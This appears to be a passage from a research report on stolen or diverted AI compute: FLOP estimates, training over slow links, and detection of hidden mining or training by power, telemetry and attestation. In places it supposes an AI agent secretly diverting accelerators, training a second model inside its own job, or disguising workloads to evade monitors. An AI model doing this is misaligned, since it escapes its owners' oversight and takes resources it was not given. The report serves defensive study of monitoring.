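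1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

By the other formula, this is enough to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

The calculation converts a sum of money into training compute and does not describe what Parks ran. The U.S. Department of Justice names neither his hardware nor its hourly price, and one of the coins he mined, Monero, is better suited to general-purpose processors. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions, and halving the utilisation would halve it. A million hours on H100s, a newer chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would deliver about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the original estimate.

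### How far that goes towards a frontier model

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The $3.5 million, converted to FLOP, comes to roughly a twentieth of that threshold.

Leading developers passed this threshold years ago. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, had identified 33 models at or above it by about the middle of 2025. It grades its estimates of training compute by confidence. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is fairly precise because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training text, while the estimate for GPT-4 is based on less certain information about the hardware and how long the run lasted. For some other models, Epoch AI worked backwards from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it checked.

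The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a larger New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for training GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models seem to need much less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

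| | FLOP | Multiple of the $3.5 million conversion |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 million of A100 time | 4.5 × 10^23 | 1 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 85 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Up to about 220 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 1,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | About 2,200 |

These figures may understate what a newcomer would need. Epoch AI explains that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. A thief who had to work out how to train a good model would need computing power for experiments too. An employee with access to the company's tested methods could skip most of them.

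The threshold is convenient, but it doesn't measure how capable or dangerous a model is. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Critics point out that the threshold reflects the technology of 2023 and that dozens more models would soon exceed it.

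Anthropic, by contrast, has urged regulators since June 2026 to lower the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It argues that better methods now let developers build very capable models with less computation. The two complaints are compatible, since a fixed threshold can cover many ordinary models and still miss some strong ones.

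### What the network has to carry

Training a model with 70 billion parameters requires combining 70 billion gradients after each step. At two bytes each, they come to 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending them once takes about 2.8 seconds over a fast data-centre link at 400 gigabits a second, and about 19 minutes over a good office connection at 1 gigabit a second.

If the run makes one such exchange after each of 100,000 steps, the transfers take a little over three days on the fast link and about three and a half years on the slow one. A mining pool's 200-byte job description crosses the slow link in less than two millionths of a second.

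Real clusters do better than this simple calculation implies. Each machine in Lablup's cluster had the equivalent of eight of the fast links, and training software can send some gradients while still computing others. It can also split a model so each machine handles only part of it.

Training over home connections would be far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, on machines that upload at 60 megabits a second. Each exchange between machines would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

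### Training over slow links

The 5,000-year figure applies to machines that exchange everything after every step. In 2023, researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. They trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss of quality, which cut the traffic by up to a factor of 500. Later methods also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers or sending only the most important ones.

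Exchanging less often makes the trained model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this effect on machines with one GPU each and connections like those in homes. The table gives its results for DiLoCo with eight machines. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing at 100 megabits a second | At 200 megabits a second | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens |
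|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 53% | 18.7 |
| 500 | 74% | 85% | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 92% | 28.2 |

At the slower speed, the machines spent most of their time waiting with 100 steps between exchanges, while with 1,000 they rarely waited but produced a much worse model. The test used about a hundredth of the text in the 70-billion-parameter example, so the exact trade-off may differ in larger runs.

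Some larger runs have gone well. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained over the internet on a trillion tokens. Its machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results, so communication took roughly 16% of the time. Epoch AI found that the model scored about as well as a conventionally trained one from the same period that had used similar compute.

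Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, pre-trained a much larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1-gigabit network and report negligible harm to its learning. They also report a 357-fold speed-up over plain training on the same slow network, but that is a very weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much time they lost by not having a fast network.

The loss probably grows as the machines are divided into more groups. Epoch AI calculates, from experiments by Charles and colleagues, that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 groups, a run would need about six times the computation of an ordinary one. Nobody has tested that many groups, so the factor of six is only a rough guide.

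*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on its consequences for AI governance, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments. It reports that DiLoCo-style methods can outperform ordinary training in some settings and work better as models grow. Both accounts could be right if the favourable settings involved few groups. The loss might then be small for a very large model spread over a few sites.

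Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines, because they can produce attempts at a task without exchanging gradients. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. These machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model, and they could keep working with a slightly outdated copy while a new one was being sent.

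Large companies could spread training over distance with far better connections, because they would own the sites and could pay for fast links between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

Scattered machines can therefore train at least some large models. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to this, even though the internet is 100 to 1,000 times slower than a data centre's network. Pluralis develops this kind of training, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But Epoch AI also thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, though it doubts anyone will gather enough machines for it this decade.

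As of December 2025, the largest models whose main training took place over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for frontier models. The $3.5 million conversion falls within that range. The compute used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, so larger runs may exist now. Templar, the biggest active network Epoch AI found, delivered 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the EU threshold in a little over four months.

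All of these projects used machines whose owners had agreed to take part. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice the load and shut it down, or a rival thief may take it over, as happened on the Ray clusters. The experiments show that training can run over slow links, but not that it would survive those conditions.

### Memory, data and lost machines

A miner needs at most a few gigabytes of memory, but training a large model takes far more. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the updates. For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1.1 terabytes, which would fill 14 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, not counting intermediate results.

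A checkpoint has to preserve most of this. Solar Open's checkpoints took about 20 gigabytes on each of 60 machines, or 1.2 terabytes in total. That is about 12 bytes for each of the model's 102 billion parameters. At the same ratio, a checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model would be 840 gigabytes and would take nearly two hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link.

Training also needs text. At around four bytes a token, 1.1 trillion tokens take up more than four terabytes. That is a modest amount for a data centre, and an AI company's cluster probably already holds suitable text, but it is far more data than a miner needs.

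Sudden losses of machines hurt training most. Suppose a job runs on 60 machines and saves a checkpoint every two and a quarter hours, as Solar Open's did. Suppose also that losing any machine sends the whole job back to its last checkpoint. If each machine drops out once a month on average, the job stops about every 12 hours and loses roughly an hour's work each time. If each drops out once a day, the job stops about every 24 minutes and almost never reaches its next checkpoint. Sixty mining machines with the same daily interruptions would lose only the time each was off.

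Training software can reduce the damage by saving more often, though each save takes time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that DiLoCo-style methods can continue when only some of the groups can exchange results. If a group disappears, the run loses that group's recent work and its contribution to training speed, but the other groups keep going.

### Why fine-tuning and inference need less

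Fine-tuning needs far less text than training from scratch. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 93 A100-hours at 40% utilisation. This costs about $330 at $3.50 an hour. The $3.5 million conversion would pay for more than 10,000 such jobs.

Ordinary fine-tuning still needs the full 1.1 terabytes of memory for a model of that size, so the accelerators have to be close together. Some methods keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of extra ones, which reduces the memory needed for gradients and running averages. A short job also loses less work when a machine fails.

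These jobs are small beside the original training, and they can change a powerful model's behaviour without coming near the compute limits in EU rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, it can use a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times the figure for the $3.5 million conversion.

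Inference with a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte A100s with a little memory left for the text it is processing. If a machine disappears, only the requests it was handling are lost.

At 40% utilisation, 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to generate about 3.2 trillion tokens. Utilisation is usually much lower during text generation, because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Even at 4%, they would generate 320 billion tokens.

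### Whether hijacked capacity could matter

Judging by the known thefts, scale alone seems to rule out a frontier training run on stolen compute. The largest hijacked Ray cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz described had the same list price as about 150 A100s, which would take 17 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The $3.5 million converts to only slightly more, about 170 A100s running continuously for eight months.

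But these thieves used rented accounts and badly secured servers. An insider or an AI agent at a leading company would start from a much larger cluster. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. One per cent of that, 7,000 H100s, could deliver 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in about six weeks at 40% utilisation. The same machines would need nearly six years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The scale required is therefore a strong argument against a covert run as large as Grok 4's, but a weak one against a run at the EU threshold.

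Training also requires machines to work together. A thousand hijacked machines in different places may have slow links, mismatched chips and owners who can shut them down at any moment. The distributed-training results make slow links less of an obstacle, but the other two problems remain. Coordination is much easier inside a single large cluster because the owner has already installed the network and storage that training requires. Someone diverting part of such a cluster would still have to keep control of enough well-connected machines at once, and cluster records would be needed to determine how often that many are idle.

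Some people worry more about how little compute a dangerous model might soon require. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Such agreements assume that a dangerous model needs more compute than anyone could assemble unobserved. If better methods keep lowering the requirement, smaller clusters become a concern, including some that a thief could plausibly seize. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

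Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more compute. By Nesov's estimate, matching Claude Fable 5 would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods. That is ten times the EU threshold, so 7,000 H100s would need well over a year. The estimate is one person's reconstruction from indirect evidence, and Nesov revised several of its assumptions in response to Anthropic's announcement.

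A thief would also need the methods that make such efficiency possible. Companies keep many of them secret, but secrecy protects less well against insiders, who may already use these methods at work.

Hijacked capacity could matter without a frontier training run, since a thief could fine-tune an existing model or run many copies of one. But a $330 fine-tuning job is hardly worth stealing compute for. Anyone with a copy of the model could rent the machines legally, so theft would make sense mainly for someone who wanted to avoid a provider's checks, or someone already inside a company who could not take its model elsewhere. Large-scale inference costs more, so a thief has a better reason to steal the compute for it, as the $600,000 loss at METR shows.

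## How well experiments detect unauthorised work

Anyone who takes over accelerators, whether for inference or for training, has to keep the owner from noticing. Experiments can measure how hard that is, because the researchers start the unauthorised work themselves and know how much of it a detector missed. Most of these experiments have looked for cryptocurrency miners, but since mid-2026 several have looked for hidden AI training.

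### Detecting miners

A miner repeats one calculation billions of times, which leaves traces. Processors have performance counters, which count low-level events such as failed attempts to find data in the chip's fast memory, and each mining algorithm triggers some of these events far more than others. Miners also tend to repeat the same few system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or let another program run. On a GPU, a miner keeps the load high and steady and fills most of the memory. On the network, it exchanges short messages with a mining pool.

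In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded the performance counters of two laptops while mining 11 currencies and running 11 ordinary tasks, such as a video call, a film and a game, with 50 recordings of each. They trained a classifier on 90% of the recordings, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. The classifier made no mistakes on one laptop and about one mistake in 1,100 decisions on the other. Five seconds of readings were enough. But a profile learned on one processor model was useless on another, so a company would need a separate profile for each model it owned.

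Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, wrote simple detection rules using GPU load and memory, based on three mining set-ups and three demanding programs on one Windows PC. Tanana then tested the rules on ten more mining set-ups and five more programs, using ordinary mining software rather than captured malware.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoGuard*, ran 123 malware samples alongside web servers and databases on 50 virtual machines, all hosted on one physical server. Their first classifier examines the mix of system calls on a whole virtual machine. If that mix looks suspicious, a second checks the recent calls of each program. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of miners caught) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

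| Signal | Tested on | Miners | Innocent programs | Result | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor counters (2019) | Two laptops | 11 currencies | 11 everyday and demanding tasks | 99.9–100% accuracy | About 0–0.1% |
| GPU load and memory (2024) | One Windows PC | 10 set-ups | 5 demanding programs | 8 of 10 caught | 1 of 5 |
| System calls (2025) | 50 virtual machines | 123 malware samples | Web servers and databases | Average F1 of 96% for machines, 92% for programs | About 1–6% of clean machines, 0.6–2.5% of clean programs |

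Only Tanana states a false-alarm rate. The other rates follow from the published precision and recall, and the figure for clean programs applies to the better of CryptoGuard's two neural networks. Each time a cloud company ran CryptoGuard's first stage on 10,000 clean virtual machines, it would wrongly flag between 100 and 600 of them. The second stage would clear many of these. Before stopping a program, CryptoGuard also looks for further evidence, such as tampering with the list of programs that start automatically.

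These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Eight catches out of ten are statistically consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. CryptoGuard's first classifier was trained on the early part of each five-minute recording and tested on the last part, so its score is little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar miners. Gangwal and colleagues did test their classifier on two Bitcoin miners that were not in its training data, and it identified them almost perfectly, presumably because all Bitcoin miners have to run the same algorithm.

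Tekiner and colleagues found similar gaps in the wider literature. Most of the detection studies they surveyed did not make clear whether the detector worked live or on stored recordings, and the studies did not measure the burden on users. Park and colleagues did, and found that their monitoring raised processor use from 0.29% to 0.35% on an idle machine, but by an average of 11% for busy server programs. Their full check takes about 85 seconds. Outside the laboratory, miners have gone undetected for far longer. Park and colleagues mention one, WatchDog, that ran for two years before anyone discovered it.

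How well a detector works depends heavily on the signal it uses. Park and colleagues compared their system, CryptoGuard, with a detector that relied on processor load. When miners used half or more of the processor, both scored about 98%. When miners used a quarter or less, the load-based detector fell to 33%, while CryptoGuard stayed near 98%. Among detectors that monitor network traffic, those that use a list of known mining pools miss any pool not on it, and those that learn traffic patterns usually identify the infected machine but not the program responsible.

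Tanana also describes two detectors from 2023 for GPU mining. One combined processor counters with the GPU's own readings and caught 99.86% of miners. The other used a magnetic sensor beside the GPU, and across 14 GPU models it caught over 98% with a false-alarm rate below 0.7%. A thief who controls the machine over the internet cannot alter this sensor, whereas the SANSAR miners falsified the readings the machine itself reported. However, somebody has to install and connect a sensor for each machine.

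### Why a mining detector may miss training

Each of these detectors was trained to distinguish mining from a particular set of legitimate programs, and none of the three sets included the training of a large AI model. On an AI company's cluster, the detectors could therefore flag legitimate work or miss unauthorised work.

A detector that looks for the marks of a mining algorithm would probably miss unauthorised training, because training does not run one. A detector that looks at GPU load might flag every training job. Tanana's miners kept the GPU about 92% busy on average and filled at least 96% of its memory, and a well-run training job can load a GPU about as heavily. The rules flagged one innocent program, PassMark, which tests computers by loading them heavily. Tanana says the findings leave it unclear whether detection would work on a machine that was also training a model.

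An owner whose GPUs are meant to be busy would soon have to switch such alarms off. General security software is unlikely to detect the unauthorised work instead because, as Tekiner and colleagues explain, it checks for harm to the victim's system, such as loss of data or control.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training produces a distinctive pattern of power draw. Accelerators draw more power while computing than while exchanging gradients, and because they all go through each step at the same time, their power draw rises and falls together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the length of this cycle at about one second. In the power model they adopted, computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange.

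The rhythm in a site's power draw is much stronger when its accelerators are synchronised. If 10,000 accelerators each swing by 100 watts at the same time, the site's draw swings by a million watts. If they swing at random moments, most of the swings cancel, and the typical total swing is only about 100 × √10,000, or 10,000 watts. Accelerators that answer customers' requests are closer to the random case, because requests arrive at different times. A single accelerator training alone doesn't pause for others, and on one A100 the rhythm was only about 0.4% of the power draw.

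A real run does not keep perfect time, since a hot chip or a congested link can slow it for minutes or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar, which follows a sound as its pitch wanders. Their detector cuts five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of 23 possible rhythms in each. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

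V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, and k_j is the rhythm that the path takes in frame j. L is the logarithm of that rhythm's strength relative to the typical strength in the same frame. λ, set at 1, is a penalty for each step to a neighbouring rhythm. A training run scores high because it has one strong rhythm that lasts and changes slowly. With inference, the best path only connects accidental peaks. One inference example scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

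Kimpson and colleagues set that threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows of innocent activity would raise an alarm. At that setting, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A simpler test that assumed a constant rhythm found 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately.

A fairly modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Ordinary cluster telemetry may be too slow. Lablup's machines reported every 30 seconds, so one reading would span about 30 training steps at this pace.

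### What disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of these settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. The table shows the detector's results against the two most effective disguises over a simulated day.

| Time watched | Caught, disguise needing 93% more compute | Caught, disguise needing 267% more compute |
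|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 27% | 45% |
| One hour | 44% | 68% |
| Six hours | 75% | 100% |
| One day | 87% | 100% |

The first row allows false alarms in 1% of windows, and the others allow them in about 0.1% of runs. The stronger disguise hid training in up to 73% of windows, but most of the runs that used it were caught within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught them all, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

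The extra compute is what disguised training needs to match the result of undisguised training. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with 30 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Solar Open, so the extra compute needed at larger scales is uncertain. They found that careful tuning reduced the 93% to about 81%.

A company that owns its cluster could supply the extra compute by buying more chips, but a thief would need more time or more stolen machines. With 93% more compute, a run like Solar Open's would last about 106 days on the same 480 accelerators instead of 55. The disguise makes the meter less likely to reveal the run, but it nearly doubles the time in which the run could be discovered by a colleague, from an invoice or during a routine inspection.

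### How false alarms add up

At a 1% false-alarm rate, one meter would raise about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. If the windows were independent, only one day in 18 would pass without a false alarm.

Suppose a company has 100 such meters and suffers one covert run in a year. The run is undisguised and lasts five days behind a single meter. The meters would raise about 105,000 false alarms over the year and about 1,400 genuine ones during the run, so only one alarm in 77 would be real. Staff who investigated each alarm separately would probably have stopped doing so long before the run began.

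Genuine alarms, however, would come almost continuously from one meter, and a test that combines windows can use this pattern. In the day-long test, Kimpson and colleagues compared each window with 5,000 innocent ones and calculated p, roughly the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high. They started a running total at 1 and multiplied it by 1/(2√p) for each window. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, and a window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by 35.

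At a site with no unauthorised work, the multiplier averages 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, so the chance of a false alarm at such a site is also at most 1 in 1,000. Two highly suspicious windows in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, and so is a long series of mildly suspicious ones.

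This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without unauthorised work. At that rate, the company with 100 meters would get about 55 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week, which a small team could investigate.

False alarms may be more common at real sites, because the guarantee assumes that innocent windows are independent of one another. An innocent machine with a steady rhythm would break that assumption and could set off the alarm every day. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that trained no model but had a similar rhythm, including a regular pulse of customer requests and a fluctuation caused by power-management hardware. Three classifiers, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate for ordinary inference, flagged all five loads at least 97% of the time. To avoid these false alarms, the owner would have to find and list such sources in advance.

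### When the diversion is a few per cent

All the power data in this study are simulated. The simulated training data are based on published measurements, such as the 30% fall in power. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves, deliberately made it noisy, and have not checked it against real recordings. They plan to measure a real group of accelerators with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

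The simulated rhythm may also be faster than that of many real runs. The detector searches for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples were trained in 100,000 steps, each step would need about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take about 11 seconds per step, or 0.09 cycles a second. Unless exchanges within a step added a faster rhythm, the owner would have to extend the search to slower cycles, which means analysing longer stretches of readings.

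The biggest difference from a covert diversion is size. In the main simulations, the run to be detected had 90% of the site's peak computing power. The rest was split equally among four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, at 1.25% each. The innocent data also included these small jobs, and the threshold allowed for them, so a thief who took about 1% of the site's computing power would look like part of the normal background.

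A share of 2% would not be much easier to find. The swing in power would be 45 times smaller than at 90%, and because the detector works with the square of the swing, the signal would be about 2,000 times weaker. The detector caught a run that drew half the power alongside unrelated work. It also caught runs that drew only 20%, the smallest share tested, but the remaining power in that test went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, so the result does not show that the detector could find a small run at a site devoted to inference.

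An owner can make a small diversion a larger share of the measured load by having each meter cover fewer machines. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a 2% diversion would occupy 200 accelerators, or 25 machines with eight each. On a meter that covered only those 25 machines, it would account for the whole load. Covering the cluster this way would take 50 meters, which together would raise 144 false alarms a day if each window were tested separately, or about one every two weeks with the day-long test.

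This works only if the machines the thief uses are close together. If an agent took 2% of every accelerator, as in the earlier example of an agent misusing its own job, each meter would register the same faint signal.

### Readings from the chip and the board

Two other studies took their readings at the accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including load, memory use, power and temperature, recorded once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier correctly judged whether a GPU was training a model in 98.2% of cases. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

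This study includes 36 mining runs among its examples of work other than training, so a training detector of this kind would not flag mining. A detector built to find mining might likewise miss training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. It caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguises it had not seen, which were designed by an imagined opponent with a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it even when disguised. That is encouraging because any large run needs many GPUs, but the largest set-up tested had only eight.

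The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem here than at a site meter, because every GPU has its own readings. With one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 3.06% means about 88 false alarms per GPU per day, or about 44,000 per day across Lablup's 504 GPUs. The errors may come mostly from a few unusual programs that staff could learn to recognise, but the published rate does not show whether they do.

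Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the software updated the model's parameters, a step that inference does not include.

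They also recorded 680 disguised traces. The classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises, and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the chip's readings. They distinguish between a cloud customer, who controls only the programs inside a rented machine, and a hardware operator, who controls all the software and can report any numbers. A thief on a company's cluster could be in either position, depending on whether the account they use has administrator rights.

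An A100 under full load draws about 370 watts, so a meter on its power cable would expose a machine that reported the GPU as idle while using it for mining or training. The owner would need to compare the meter reading with the machine's report, but would not need a classifier.

Neither study's classifier would have a reason to flag accelerators that only produced attempts for covert reinforcement learning, since that work is inference.

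### What an owner knows that an inspector does not

Most of the studies of hidden training are about how an outside inspector, such as an agency that enforces an agreement to limit AI development, could tell whether a site that claims to do only inference is secretly training a model. The inspector suspects the site's operator, so it can't rely on the operator's records or software.

An owner who suspects an intruder or a dishonest employee instead wants to know whether anyone is doing unapproved work. The owner can read the scheduler's records, ask the person named on a job what it is for, and stop the job if the answer is unsatisfactory. The owner also usually faces a weaker opponent than an inspector does, because a thief may control only one account or a few machines, while an operator can rearrange a whole site to deceive an inspector.

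The newest experiment is the closest to the owner's position. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a detector no examples of training. The detector learned only what one H200's supply current looked like when the GPU was idle or serving a small language model, which was the declared work, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes in a day of recordings, including some that lasted only five seconds, with a typical delay of three seconds.

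This detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the accelerator spent only 28 minutes of that time serving the model and was idle for the rest. It raised none in those 28 minutes, which is statistically consistent with a rate of up to six an hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would mean nearly 1,400 a day across Lablup's 504 accelerators, unless the owner combined the results as in the day-long test.

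An alarm from this detector means that work is undeclared, not that it is training. The detector also raised alarms almost continuously when the accelerator did work unrelated to AI. An inspector who cares only about training would have to investigate further. This breadth is an advantage for an owner, because unauthorised use is theft whether it is for training, inference or mining.

The list of declared work used to train the detector has to be complete. When Kimpson left idle time out of the training data, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time. The recordings also have to cover several days. In a smaller check, a detector trained on a few minutes from one day raised alarms on 29% of the same work on other days. A service that runs one model for months could keep its training data up to date, but this would be much harder for a research cluster where staff try something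 new every day.

Research clusters have a more basic difficulty. In one test, Kimpson included ordinary model training in the examples the detector learned from. The detector learned to accept training as normal, then missed another training run completely and raised no alarm. Kimpson treats this as a way for an operator to corrupt the check. At a company that trains models, it would happen in normal operation because the declared work has to include approved training. The detector would then have no obvious way to tell an approved run from an unapproved one.

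Job records can help show whether the training detected by power readings was authorised. Suppose the readings show training on 60 machines, while the scheduler lists approved training on 52 and customer requests on the other eight. The owner then knows which eight machines to examine. An inspector with only a site-wide meter would see that training was under way, which the operator in this case had already admitted. The records also leave fewer alarms to pursue, because an alarm for training matters only where the scheduler lists something else. Any sustained load on a spare machine is suspicious.

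This comparison fails if the thief has labelled the work as an approved training job, because then the power readings and the record agree. An employee could do this by running a private experiment under a real project's name, and an AI agent could do it by training a second model within its own job. No sensor in these studies measures whether a manager wanted the result, so the owner would have to compare the project's output with the accelerator-hours and energy it used.

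Owners can also test their monitors more easily than inspectors can, by starting an unauthorised job themselves and seeing whether anyone notices. Kimpson recommends planting known training like this, but found that an easy test can mislead. One faulty version of the detector still flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed a hidden run entirely. A planted job therefore has to resemble the diversion the owner fears. For an AI company, that probably means a small training run, under a plausible name, among many approved ones.

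## What attestation can prove about a cluster

The SANSAR miners could make busy GPUs look idle because the readings passed through software they had altered. Attestation addresses this weakness. A chip inside the machine holds a key that the operating system can't read, and uses it to sign a statement of what firmware and software the machine is running. An owner who trusts the chip can then check what the machine is running without trusting its operating system.

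GPU attestation is used commercially mainly for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and models from whoever runs the server. An owner looking for diverted capacity instead needs to know whether anyone approved the work.

### From a key in the chip to a refusal

In attestation, a chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how Nvidia's H100 does this, because Nvidia has published only part of the design. The factory burns a unique private key into each GPU, where only a small security processor can use it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

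When the GPU starts, permanent code on the chip checks the first piece of firmware for Nvidia's signature, and each piece checks the next. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. Servers can start in a similar way and halt if they find an unsigned program.

The GPU also measures each component it loads by computing a hash of it. Changing one instruction in the firmware would produce a completely different hash. The GPU derives the key that signs its reports from its permanent secret and some of these hashes, so altered firmware would also change the signing key.

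A program called a verifier then requests a report and sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU has to include that number in the signed report, which stops an intruder from submitting an old report. The report contains up to 64 measurements. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia's own. It uses a stored copy of Nvidia's certificate because the driver could supply a false one. It also checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates has been revoked, then downloads the approved measurements for that firmware and driver and compares them with the report. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

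A GPU can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia repairs some GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes their measurements. It warns that these repaired GPUs can fail attestation with certain older drivers.

In the last step, the GPU releases the keys that protect its traffic only after the verifier has accepted the whole chain, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a second barrier, a service called Trustee that holds secrets such as passwords and the keys to encrypted programs. By default, Trustee withholds these secrets from any machine that has not presented valid evidence.

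Withholding secrets from a suspect machine doesn't switch it off. The same GPUs also have an ordinary mode that works without attestation, and a thief who brings their own program and data may not need the owner's secrets. An owner who wants to prevent diversion has to make the scheduler or the network reject machines that fail attestation, and treat a missing report as seriously as a bad one.

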